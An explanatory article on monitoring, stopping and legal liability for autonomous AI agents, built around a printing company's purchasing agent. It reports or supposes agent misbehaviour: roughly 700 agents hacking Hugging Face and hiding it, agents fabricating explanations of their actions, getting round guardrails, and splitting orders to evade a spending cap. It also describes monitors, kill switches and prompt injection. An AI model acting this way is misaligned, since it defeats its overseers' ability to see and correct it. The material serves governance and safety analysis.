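# Observability, control and liability for autonomous AI agents

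## What it means to watch an agent, to stop it and to be liable for it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools, accounts or other software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies. Observability, or monitoring, is the ability to know what an agent is doing or has done, from logs, traces (step-by-step records of a run) and alerts. Control is the ability to block, pause, limit, stop or reverse what the agent does. A company can observe an agent without being able to control it. Liability rules decide who bears the loss if the agent does damage.

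The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), non-binding guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that human oversight of the system is limited.

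### A purchasing agent and the companies around it

A printing company might use an agent to keep its warehouse stocked with paper, ink and cleaning solvent. The agent reads the stock figures, emails sellers for quotes, compares the answers and places orders through the company's account. The company sets the goal, and the agent decides whom to write to, how much to buy and when. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the company's part goal autonomy and the agent's part solution autonomy, and they trace unexpected actions to solution autonomy. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) contrasts agents with conventional services, where a programmer can list every call the service might make by reading its code. No such list exists for an agent, because a model picks the action and composes its details during the run.

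Anthropic tried something close to this in 2025, when it had its AI model Claude stock an office vending machine and set its prices. Claude lost money over the month-long trial. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A second round in Anthropic's own offices, with better models and another agent acting as chief executive, went much better. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

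Several companies help build or run the printing company's agent. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer, here the printing company, uses the agent and gives it access and credentials. A supplier is any company in between, such as an integrator, a cloud host or a software vendor. Other sources use different terms. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, calls the developer the "provider", while Reed and colleagues call the supplier the "deployer" and the deployer the "user". The seller of paper or solvent had no part in setting up the agent and only receives its emails and orders. In a typical arrangement, where the model runs on the developer's servers, each party can see and control roughly the following.

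| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Test results, known failure modes and the requests that reach its servers | The model, or a customer's access to it; rarely a single order |
| Supplier of the purchasing software | The agent's steps inside that software | The workflow, or its connection to email and ordering |
| Deployer (the printing company) | Stock, budget, mailbox, orders and any logs the supplier shares | The agent's credentials, its spending limit and outgoing payments |
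| Seller | The emails and orders that arrive | Its own acceptance and delivery of an order |

Who can observe and stop an agent depends on how it is set up. If the printing company downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, the developer can't see what the agent does or stop it. If the company instead buys a finished agent from outside, the company itself may find it hard to observe and control the agent, as IMDA warns deployers.

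Knowledge is also divided along the chain. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not that the printing company will use it to buy solvent. The company knows about the solvent but may never learn of those failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system, and that placing the whole regulatory burden on one actor makes it responsible for things it doesn't know about and can't control. Better disclosure would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because some risks appear only once a supplier has connected a particular model to particular tools.

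### Seeing and steering in control theory

Engineers distinguished observing a system from controlling it long before anyone built an AI agent. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman wrote in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* that controlling a physical object, which engineers call the plant, requires the ability to change certain quantities, the inputs, and to measure others, the outputs. In a car, the steering wheel and accelerator are inputs, and the speed on the speedometer is an output. Kalman called a plant completely controllable if, from every state, some input signal can bring it to the desired state in a finite time. He called it completely observable if measurements of the output over a finite time are enough to work out its state.

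In modern notation a simple version of such a system is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

where x(t) is the state at step t, meaning the smallest set of numbers from which one can predict what comes next. The input is u(t) and the output is y(t). The matrix A describes how the state develops if left alone, B how the input acts on it, and C which parts of it reach the instruments. With n state variables, the system is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B span all n dimensions. It is observable exactly when the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ do.

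Now let C be the identity matrix and B be zero. The output equals the state, so an observer can read every variable at every step, and the system passes the test for observability. But every column in the test for controllability is zero, and the state is x(t) = Aᵗx(0) whatever the input u. Suppose x is the money that the purchasing agent has committed, and a fault makes it grow by half every hour. After one hour $1,000 becomes $1,500, after two it becomes $2,250, and after six it is about $11,400. The company's dashboard can show each figure to the cent, but no input can change them. Kalman called a plant with no input "free" and defined observability for such plants.

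Most real systems can be observed and controlled only in part. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, proved that a linear system splits into as many as four parts, which can be both observed and controlled, only observed, only controlled, or neither. The purchasing agent has rough counterparts of all four. The company can see and cancel an order still in its own queue. It can see an email that has reached the seller's inbox but cannot get it back. If the agent has enlisted a helper agent on another firm's servers, the company may be able to revoke the helper's password but not see its work. The company can neither see nor control what the seller does inside its factory in response to an order.

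An agent is not a linear system, and nobody can write down its state matrix, A. But the algebra of linear systems shows that the ability to observe a system and the ability to control it are logically independent, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

Kalman noted that if a plant's state tends to grow by itself and the operator's input is limited, the operator can bring back only a limited range of states, even when the plant is controllable. For example, let x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with u between -1 and 1. Starting from 0.9, the operator can push the state to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then zero. From 1.1, the hardest possible push gives 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, and the state keeps growing. A stop that works early may be useless later, which is why response time, the time from the start of a harmful action to its end, matters so much.

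Control still depends on observation. Kalman asked which rule for setting a system's input brings every state to rest in the fewest steps, and found that the rule has to compute the input from the measured state. He derived the need for feedback rather than assuming it. A kill switch, a means of halting an agent or a group of agents at once, also requires observation, because a printing company that has one but no logs doesn't know when to use it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes the monitoring tools now sold for agents as retrospective, because they collect data for later inspection and do not directly influence the agent during its run. That description fits the tools on their own, but once an engineer connects an alert to a switch, the same data supplies the measurements for a feedback loop.

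A company does not need to see everything its agents do, according to Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, who defines control as having "signals good enough to act on". Adomaitis describes a two-week trial in which several agents built a large piece of software with little human help. The agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to pass a perfect check, and made progress again once they could leave small faults to fix later. This is an anecdote from a blog post that gives no figures, but it suggests that checking every step can stall the work. Some controls need no live observation. A $500 cap on orders works when nobody is watching, although whoever set it had to know what a normal order looks like.

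### Before, during and after an order

The cap controls the agent before it acts. It is a hard limit, meaning a restriction enforced outside the agent that instructions cannot override. An approval gate also works in advance, by holding the order until a person or another system allows it. IMDA prefers restrictions built into the system to instructions written into a prompt, because an agent cannot call a tool that the access controls block.

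While the agent is working, the company can pause or stop it, for instance by cancelling its credentials. But IMDA warns that agents decide so fast that it is hard for oversight mechanisms to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it does harm.

After the agent has acted, the company can still try to cancel the order, return the goods or pay for the damage, but it often needs someone else's consent. Suppose a printing company's agent has ordered forty pallets of paper instead of four. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, drafted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, makes the company that uses the system responsible for the transaction, unless the other side knew or ought to have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has force only where a country enacts it, but where this one applies, a seller with no reason to suspect a mistake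 could hold the printing company to all forty pallets.

Irreversible actions matter most because they leave the company few chances to intervene. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can move it. An email to an outsider, a payment or a signed contract is much harder to undo, so IMDA treats reversibility as a separate factor in judging how risky an agent is. If nobody can reverse an action, the third stage offers only compensation. If the action also takes a fraction of a second, as sending an email does, there is almost no second stage, and any control the company wants must come before the action. One common way of running agents, which IMDA labels "agent operates, human observes", requires no approvals and relies on audits after the fact, so it suits work that the company can redo.

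IMDA published a case study of how Dayos, a business-automation company in Singapore, sorted its own IT requests along these lines. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not work on the last 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the scheme works. The printing company could likewise let its agent reorder paper freely but hold every solvent order for approval.

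### Ways of being liable

Suppose the company has no such gate. The agent orders the wrong solvent, and the fumes injure an electrician working in the warehouse.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The electrician would have to show that the printing company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury, perhaps by letting an agent buy chemicals unchecked. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that, under US law, the company may be at fault for how it selected or supervised the agent.

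Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. If it applied to the agent's purchases, the electrician would need to prove only that the purchase caused the injury. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had monitored the agent carefully.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employee. If a human buyer had carelessly ordered the solvent in the course of the job, the company would have to pay even if it had trained that buyer well. Lawyers disagree about whether a company can be vicariously liable for an AI agent. Gabison and Xian think US law could hold the company liable if it exercises enough control over the agent. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under a senior judge, took the opposite view in a non-binding statement of July 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal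 Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted when discussing the January 2026 draft of the statement.

Product liability holds those who make or sell a product liable for harm caused by a defect in it. US law recognises defects in design, manufacture and warnings, and Gabison and Xian note that an injured person may claim against anyone in the supply chain, usually under strict liability. The electrician might sue the developer or the supplier, arguing that a design flaw led the agent to confuse two solvents. Either could reply that the agent is a service, not a product.

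An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's loss. If the supplier has given one to the printing company, the company pays the electrician and recovers the money from the supplier. The electrician can still sue the company, which bears the loss if the supplier is insolvent.

Most of these rules developed around people who could foresee a danger and act on it. But the UK taskforce's draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* says the term was meant to capture unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and a user's limited ability to control the result. A company that puts such a system in charge of its purchasing therefore has to settle, before switching it on, whether watching the agent is enough and who is liable when nobody can stop it.

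## The case for relying on monitoring

The argument for monitoring is that a company should let most agents work, record what they do and correct their mistakes afterwards. The printing company might keep a few hard limits for orders that could bankrupt it or hurt someone. Its agent would do everything else, from reordering paper to chasing a late delivery, without asking permission, and the company would rely on its records to learn that something had gone wrong. The argument depends on how much those records show, and on whether the usual alternative, having a person approve each step, works any better.

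### What a trace records

Monitoring tools for ordinary web services track a request and its response. Agents need more detailed monitoring, because a single request can set off dozens of calls to models and tools, and each result shapes the next step. An article in O'Reilly Radar, a publication for software engineers, recommends recording every turn of the agent's loop, in which it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Monitoring software builds this record, called a trace, from linked spans. Each span is a timed entry for one event, with the run's ID and a pointer to the step that led to it.

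A full trace contains the user's request, the prompts sent to the model, each tool call with its parameters, the account and permissions the agent used, and the result. It also shows whether a rule allowed, changed or refused the action, and why the run ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project, gives many of these fields shared names. The named fields include the agent's identifier and version number, and a conversation number that links its steps. Monitoring companies such as Honeycomb already use these names, although the standard had no official release by 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

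Alerts come from rules or from a second model. A rule compares fields in the trace with a threshold. O'Reilly Radar gives a query that finds every run from the past week that took more than ten turns, pulled more than ten million bytes from one tool, hit its loop limit or tried something that a control had to rewrite. A second model reads the agent's steps and judges whether they fit the user's request. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, notes that such a monitor works at a speed and cost no human can match, though using the same model as both agent and monitor may double the cost.

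Suppose the warehouse manager asks the purchasing agent for enough paper to cover next week. The company needs 40 bundles, and sellers pack ten to a pallet, so the right order is four pallets. The company has set no cap on the agent's orders. A trace of the run might look like this.

| Time | Step | What the trace holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Request | "Order enough paper for next week"; run number; agent version |
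| 09:00:03 | Stock lookup | Read-only access to the warehouse system; result: 40 bundles needed |
| 09:00:09 | Emails to three sellers | Company mailbox; the text of each email, asking the price of 40 pallets |
| 09:14:30 | Mailbox check | Three quotes, the lowest at $600 a pallet |
| 09:14:41 | Order | Purchasing account; 40 pallets for $24,000; the seller's system accepts |
| 09:14:43 | Alert | Rule: the order is more than three times the usual four pallets |

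The alert arrives two seconds after the seller has accepted. An ordinary log would show only a successful order, but anyone who opens this trace can see that the agent confused bundles with pallets at 09:00:09. The company can ask the seller to cut the order to four pallets, and an engineer can prevent a repeat of the mistake by making the stock system report in pallets. A second model that compared the emails with the stock figure could have raised the alarm more than fourteen minutes before the order.

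### Finding problems and tracing their causes

O'Reilly Radar writes that "you can't govern what you can't see." Even setting a spending cap requires knowing what a normal order looks like. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that developers can design agents to automatically keep detailed records of their activities, so in some ways their actions are easier to follow than a person's. It also raises the same concern as IMDA about agents' speed.

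In January 2024, when agents still failed at many simple tasks, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examined three ways of keeping track of them.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output. A bank or seller can use it to recognize that it is dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. An attached "agent card" could list the agent's goals, permissions and safety test results, and the companies responsible for the agent. A seller could refuse orders from agents without a card.

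Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen. Chan and colleagues thought it best suited to clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on usage, because each action has to be checked immediately. A monitor could also pause a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud, so their version of monitoring includes some control.

Activity logs help detect harm that nobody can recognise at the time. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job applicants. A year of records might reveal a bias that no single rejection would. Logs also let an investigator connect an outcome to a particular instruction. In the example of the paper order, the log shows that the manager's request was reasonable and the stock figure was correct, so the agent's interpretation was at fault. The company can take that evidence to the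 agent's supplier, but the log may also become evidence against the company.

Companies have taken up these proposals unevenly. Logging has advanced furthest. The OpenTelemetry draft includes an agent identifier, but it labels the deployer's own records and does not by itself give a seller any information. Real-time checks have reached coding agents. Anthropic made them the default for many users of its agent Claude Code in August 2026, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. Outsiders often can't tell what other products do. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. A ZDNET report reposted by beSpacific quotes the survey as saying it is unclear whether many business agents have any monitoring of individual runs. Some of those companies may monitor carefully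 without saying so publicly, but a deployer choosing between products can't tell which ones do.

### Approval fatigue

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues worried that people who had to approve many decisions quickly would stop considering each one, and that approval would become a "rubber stamp". Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when they think a decision deserves their attention.

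Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% once a tester had seen fifty requests. A second model, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's figures imply that 110 of the commands, about one in ten, got past both the tester and the model.

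The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer with a live product. Anthropic was also testing its own feature. In real use, some people avoid the requests altogether by bypassing permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

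*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but less dramatic pattern in public software projects. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

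Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the rise in approvals may have been a reasonable response to better agents. They lean towards habituation as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. Yet most late reviews did not end in approval, so reviewers were far from approving everything automatically. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals, but from the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

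Approval also takes time. A person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several agents run in parallel, as Vorwerck (2026) observes of Claude Code in *Running auto mode in production*.

This evidence counts against asking a person to approve everything, but it supports monitoring less directly than it appears to. The second model that outperformed the testers blocked dangerous commands before they ran, rather than recording them for someone to correct later, so it was an automated approval gate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

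### When a mistake is cheap to undo

Correction afterwards makes most sense where mistakes cost little to put right. Let c be the cost of having someone check an order, p the chance that the order is wrong, q the share of wrong orders that the checker catches, and L the cost of putting a wrong order right after it has gone out. Checking each order pays for itself only if

pqL > c

Suppose a check takes two minutes of someone's time and costs $1, and one order in a hundred is wrong. If returning the wrong paper costs $40, a perfect checker saves an average of 40 cents per order, which is less than the check costs. If a wrong drum of solvent leads to $20,000 in damage, a checker who catches only 13.6% of mistakes still saves an average of about $27 per order. On cost alone, monitoring is better for paper and an approval gate is better for solvent. This calculation leaves out an injured worker's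 suffering, which is a further reason not to rely on correcting solvent mistakes afterwards.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the best available estimate of how many of an agent's actions resemble the paper order. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from business customers and others who build on Claude, and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval.

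That supports the claim that most of what agents do can be undone, but the average obscures differences between kinds of work. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Long coding sessions, with their many small edits, also counted for more than jobs that agents finish in a few steps. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and by that standard so is every request for a quote that the purchasing agent sends, even if most do no harm. Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions.

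### Gaps in the record

The paper-order trace was unusually complete. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording a tool's parameters and results optional, and advises against capturing prompts or outputs by default because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. Under those defaults, the trace would show that the agent placed an order at 09:14:41 but not that it was for 40 pallets. The quantity would be recorded only in the ordering system, so a rule that checked order quantities using the trace alone could never fire.

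The company can turn on full recording, or store the contents separately under tighter access and keep only a reference to them in the trace. Either choice costs money and raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues note that if agents act for people in much of life, records about the agents will also be about those people. They suggest collecting detail in proportion to the risk. The printing company might, for example, keep full records of solvent orders and only totals for stationery.

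An agent that logs its own actions may leave something out, so O'Reilly Radar recommends recording actions at a point the agent can't avoid, such as the software that passes its orders to sellers. Even then, the record stops where another company's systems begin. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from business customers into a single session, so the model's developer may see every request and still not know what the agent was doing.

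Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not explain what they do. Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models sometimes did not rely on the reasoning they wrote. Asking the agent afterwards is no better, because it is likely to make up a plausible account. The purchasing agent might say it ordered 40 pallets to get a bulk discount when it had confused the units. Defenders of monitoring can answer that the company needs to know what the agent ordered and which figures it had read, and the trace records both whatever the agent writes. That is enough to cancel the order, but it is less useful for preventing the next one, because the company may fix the wrong problem.

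Monitors also miss some misconduct, whether they rely on rules, on a second model or on people.

In a blog post summarising the 2024 proposals, Chan concedes that "information is insufficient for reducing risks" and that companies also need effective ways to use it, because delay could be harmful.

### How experienced users supervise an agent

The Anthropic autonomy study also looked at how people act on what they see, analysing whole Claude Code sessions as well as single tool calls. People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

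Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, who had about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. The difference suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, since that should have led them to interrupt less. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

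There are other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and Claude Code at the time required newcomers to approve each action by default. The study covers only a few months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. An interruption also does not mean that the user prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study does not report how often users foresaw a harmful action and stopped it in time.

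Even on Anthropic's reading, the figures do not support monitoring alone, because experienced users could also stop the agent by interrupting it. Without that ability, a user who approved fewer actions could only have watched the results. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, but its test of good oversight is "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The study is therefore evidence for monitoring together with the ability to stop the agent, and for leaving users some freedom in how they combine the two.

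The evidence also comes from people who were mostly writing software and could check the result before releasing it. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the longest one in a thousand ran for only about 45 minutes. The printing company's agent may send its orders at three in the morning, when nobody is there to interrupt it.

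## The case for requiring the power to stop

Supporters of requiring the power to stop argue that no agent should run unless someone can block its actions in advance or halt it partway through. An agent that places orders overnight, for example, needs limits that work while everyone is asleep. Supporters also want good records, but they object to relying on records alone because logging an order does not cancel it.

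Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent buy a $600 pallet of paper every minute. The company owes $12,000 if someone stops the agent after 20 minutes, but if nobody can stop it, the debt grows until the fault happens to end. A hard limit of $3,000 a day caps each day's debt at that amount, however slowly people react. Monitoring reduces the loss only if it leads someone to stop the agent sooner, or if the seller agrees to take the paper back.

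### Authority outside the model

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that a company should distrust its AI model from the start and contain it. He reasons that engineers could trace a conventional program's behaviour to particular code, but nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights (the numbers that training sets). Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella compares containment to an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, picks out the related point that a developer's assurances do not relieve the company of its own responsibility.

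Nadella wants companies to treat models as insider risks, a security term for people who could do damage with access they legitimately hold. Insiders can cause harm through malice, by mistake or because an attacker has tricked them, so employers already verify identities, limit privileges and keep logs. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, an essay on corporate governance, Mark Neely (2026) gives the example of a brilliant analyst who has no signing rights on the treasury account. Whether an agent is able to do something is a separate question from whether it is allowed to, and Neely complains that most companies settle both with a single click when they deploy an agent.

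This argument is also an objection to part of the case for monitoring. In Anthropic's experiment, a second model blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Nadella encourages companies to have models test one another, but warns that this can leave them with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. He therefore wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. He traces this idea to a security principle from the 1970s, under which no program may get around or alter the safeguards that limit its access. Nadella has a commercial interest in this conclusion because Microsoft sells cloud and identity software that companies could use to build such controls, although the principle long predates that software.

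Reed and colleagues reach a similar view from the study of regulation. They argue that a company must use technical means to keep an agent from making decisions beyond what the company expected, and that a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions is not enough. They draw on data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, has required companies since 2018 to build privacy into a system's design.

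Reed and colleagues also want real-time oversight. Reviewers would see logs, test results and documentation while the agent runs, and would know whom to alert. Reed and colleagues are more tentative about the power to stop, suggesting only that reviewers should "possibly" have authority to suspend the system. They expect AI systems to do most of this supervising, which could recreate Nadella's nested black boxes unless hard limits back up that supervision. Microsoft helped fund this research too, although the paper states that its views are the authors' own.

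The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, demands an off-switch in its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It calls human control "non-negotiable", so its argument does not depend on how much money a stop would save.

### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

The printing company could write "never spend more than $3,000 a day" into the agent's prompt. That instruction would influence the model's next action, but so would the stock figures and the sellers' emails. It would make a large order less likely, but the ordering tool would still place one if the model called it. If the company set the limit in its payment system instead, the system would block any order that exceeded it, whatever the model had written.

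An instruction can fail in ordinary ways. An agent that mistook $600, the price of one pallet, for the price of ten would calculate that forty pallets cost $2,400, and would place the $24,000 order as if it were within the limit. A seller's email might contain text that the model treats as a new instruction, a weakness that attackers exploit with a technique called prompt injection. In a long run, the software may shorten the conversation to save space and drop the instruction.

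Small failure rates add up. Suppose the agent follows the instruction 99.9% of the time, and the instruction matters for 2,000 actions a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Training a model to accept limits helps, but it has the same weakness. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require those models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to count any breach as a failure. A purchasing agent that followed the code should report that it could not buy the paper rather than get around the spending limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the company would take public comments for six weeks and then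 use the code in training.

In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Suleyman called the attack a "warning shot". Mistakes are harder to correct from the record when agents hide what they do, so it would help if models were reliably willing to stop. But training changes what a model tends to do without removing its access to anything. And if an attacker has taken control of the model, which Nadella wants companies to assume is possible, the model may no longer be willing to stop.

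The draft code therefore supplements external controls but cannot replace them. As of July 2025, Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, a separate document that is part of its customer terms, already required customers to put strong technical controls of this kind on the decisions and actions of their applications.

Hard limits can fail too. *Who May Command* (2026), from GARP, an association of risk managers, warns that a permission meant for a simulated environment can become a path into the real one. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that training may reward agents for getting round guardrails. A limit also covers only the route it is placed on. If the company blocks the agent's ordering tool but not its email, the agent can still email a seller to ask for forty pallets, and that request may be a binding order. Nadella acknowledges that more advanced models will need more advanced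 containment.

### Eight ways to block or stop an agent

The table goes from controls that work before the agent starts to those that repair damage afterwards.

| Means | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | Use of a tool or account that the company never gave the agent | Everything the agent can still reach | The deployer's administrator |
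| Spending or rate cap | Orders beyond a set amount or number | Bad orders below the cap | The deployer, its bank or the supplier |
| Approval gate | One action, until someone allows it | The agent's other work | A manager at the deployer |
| Paused session | The next step of one run | The step in progress, other runs and helper agents | Whoever operates the session |
| Revoked credentials | New requests through one account | The agent itself, its other accounts and orders already placed | The deployer's administrator or the connected service |
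| Fleet stop | Every agent connected to the switch | Agents outside it and orders already placed | The deployer's or supplier's operations team |
| Computing shutdown | Every program on the machines | Copies elsewhere, and anything that sellers or banks have accepted | Whoever runs the machines |
| Restored backup | Nothing; it reverses changes to the company's own data | Emails, payments and deliveries | The deployer's IT staff or cloud host |

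Withholding a permission is the simplest of these controls, because nobody has to decide anything quickly. An agent that compares prices has to read the stock system and write emails, but it does not need to delete supplier records or change its own spending limit.

Caps limit the damage from mistakes that nobody has foreseen. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Max Hemingway, 2026) retells the story of four agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth in a loop. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until someone opened a $47,000 invoice. The story is second-hand, from a post on a developers' website. If the charges built up evenly, a cap of $500 a day would have halted the agents within three hours.

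The company also has to choose what the cap applies to. If the limit is $5,000 per order, an agent can get past it by splitting a $24,000 purchase into five orders. A cap on the day's total spending prevents this.

An approval gate works only if the person behind it can make a real decision. GARP points out that someone may appear in the diagram as the human in charge but have no meaningful command, for instance because they do not understand the agent's plan. The gate should show the quantity, price and seller, and the software should send exactly what the person approved, so that the agent cannot change the order afterwards. If nobody answers, the order should wait.

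Engineers can make a session easy to pause by having the software check a switch before each step. Hemingway wrote a toy agent that calls a pretend paid tool five times a second and never stops on its own. He then added an external switch and a limit of 50 steps. The step limit alone would end the loop after about ten seconds. A step already under way when someone uses the switch still finishes, so a pause can come too late to prevent an order.

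The switch also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Hemingway's demonstration uses an environment variable, a setting that people outside a program normally can't change once it is running. For real use, the post recommends an external store. The toy agent contains no AI model, so the demonstration shows the logic of a switch but doesn't test how a capable agent would respond to one.

Revoking credentials can work even when the agent's own software ignores a pause, because the ordering system or the bank refuses the agent's request. It may not take effect at once, because many services issue temporary digital passes called access tokens, and some never check whether a token has been cancelled before it expires. An agent with a one-hour token can keep its access for up to an hour. The agent may also have a second password, or have handed work to a helper agent that has its own.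 The company needs a list of these credentials before an emergency.

Some faults, such as a bad model update, affect many agents at once, and a person could not stop 700 agents one at a time. A fleet stop halts them together. Salesforce markets an "Agent Kill Switch" for MuleSoft, its software for connecting business systems. It is unclear from the name whether the product pauses sessions, revokes credentials or only blocks traffic. A switch in integration software can stop only the agents that a company has connected to it, so an agent that an employee set up privately would keep running.

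Shutting down the machines an agent runs on can stop it when nothing else does, but it also stops every other program on those machines. Cloud software often restarts a program that has stopped unexpectedly, so the operator has to turn off automatic restarts too. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the printing company can only ask the supplier to stop it, and the two may disagree about whether to.

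Restoring a backup makes sense only after another control has stopped the agent. Suppose the company restores its purchasing records to their 09:00 state. The forty-pallet order from 09:14 disappears from those records, but the seller still has the order and delivers it. The company also loses any genuine work since 09:00. If the agent's account could delete backups, there may be nothing to restore.

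### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent halfway can leave the company worse off than letting it finish. Suppose the purchasing agent switches solvent suppliers by cancelling the old contract and then signing a new one. If someone stops it between the two steps, the company has no solvent on order. Or suppose someone stops the agent after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment. A clerk then sees the invoice listed as unpaid and pays it again.

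Switching something off may disrupt other programs that depend on it. If a purchasing agent shares an account with the payroll software, revoking that account's credentials also stops wage payments. According to Neely, Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November 2026 that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Separate identities also let a company stop one agent without stopping others.

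A safe stopped state depends on the job. A train is usually safe once it stands still, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going until it can land. The purchasing agent is in a safe state only if it can send nothing more and someone can tell which transactions finished. Within one database, engineers can group steps so that either all of them take effect or none does. They usually can't do that across the systems of a seller and a bank, so the company has to prepare a reversing step for each kind of action, such as a cancellation request for an order. If each payment carries a unique number, the bank can reject a duplicate.

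The company also has to keep buying supplies while the agent is stopped. A clerk could take over, or a simple program could reorder four pallets whenever stock falls below a fixed level. Stopping the agent must not erase its logs, because whoever restarts it needs to know what went wrong.

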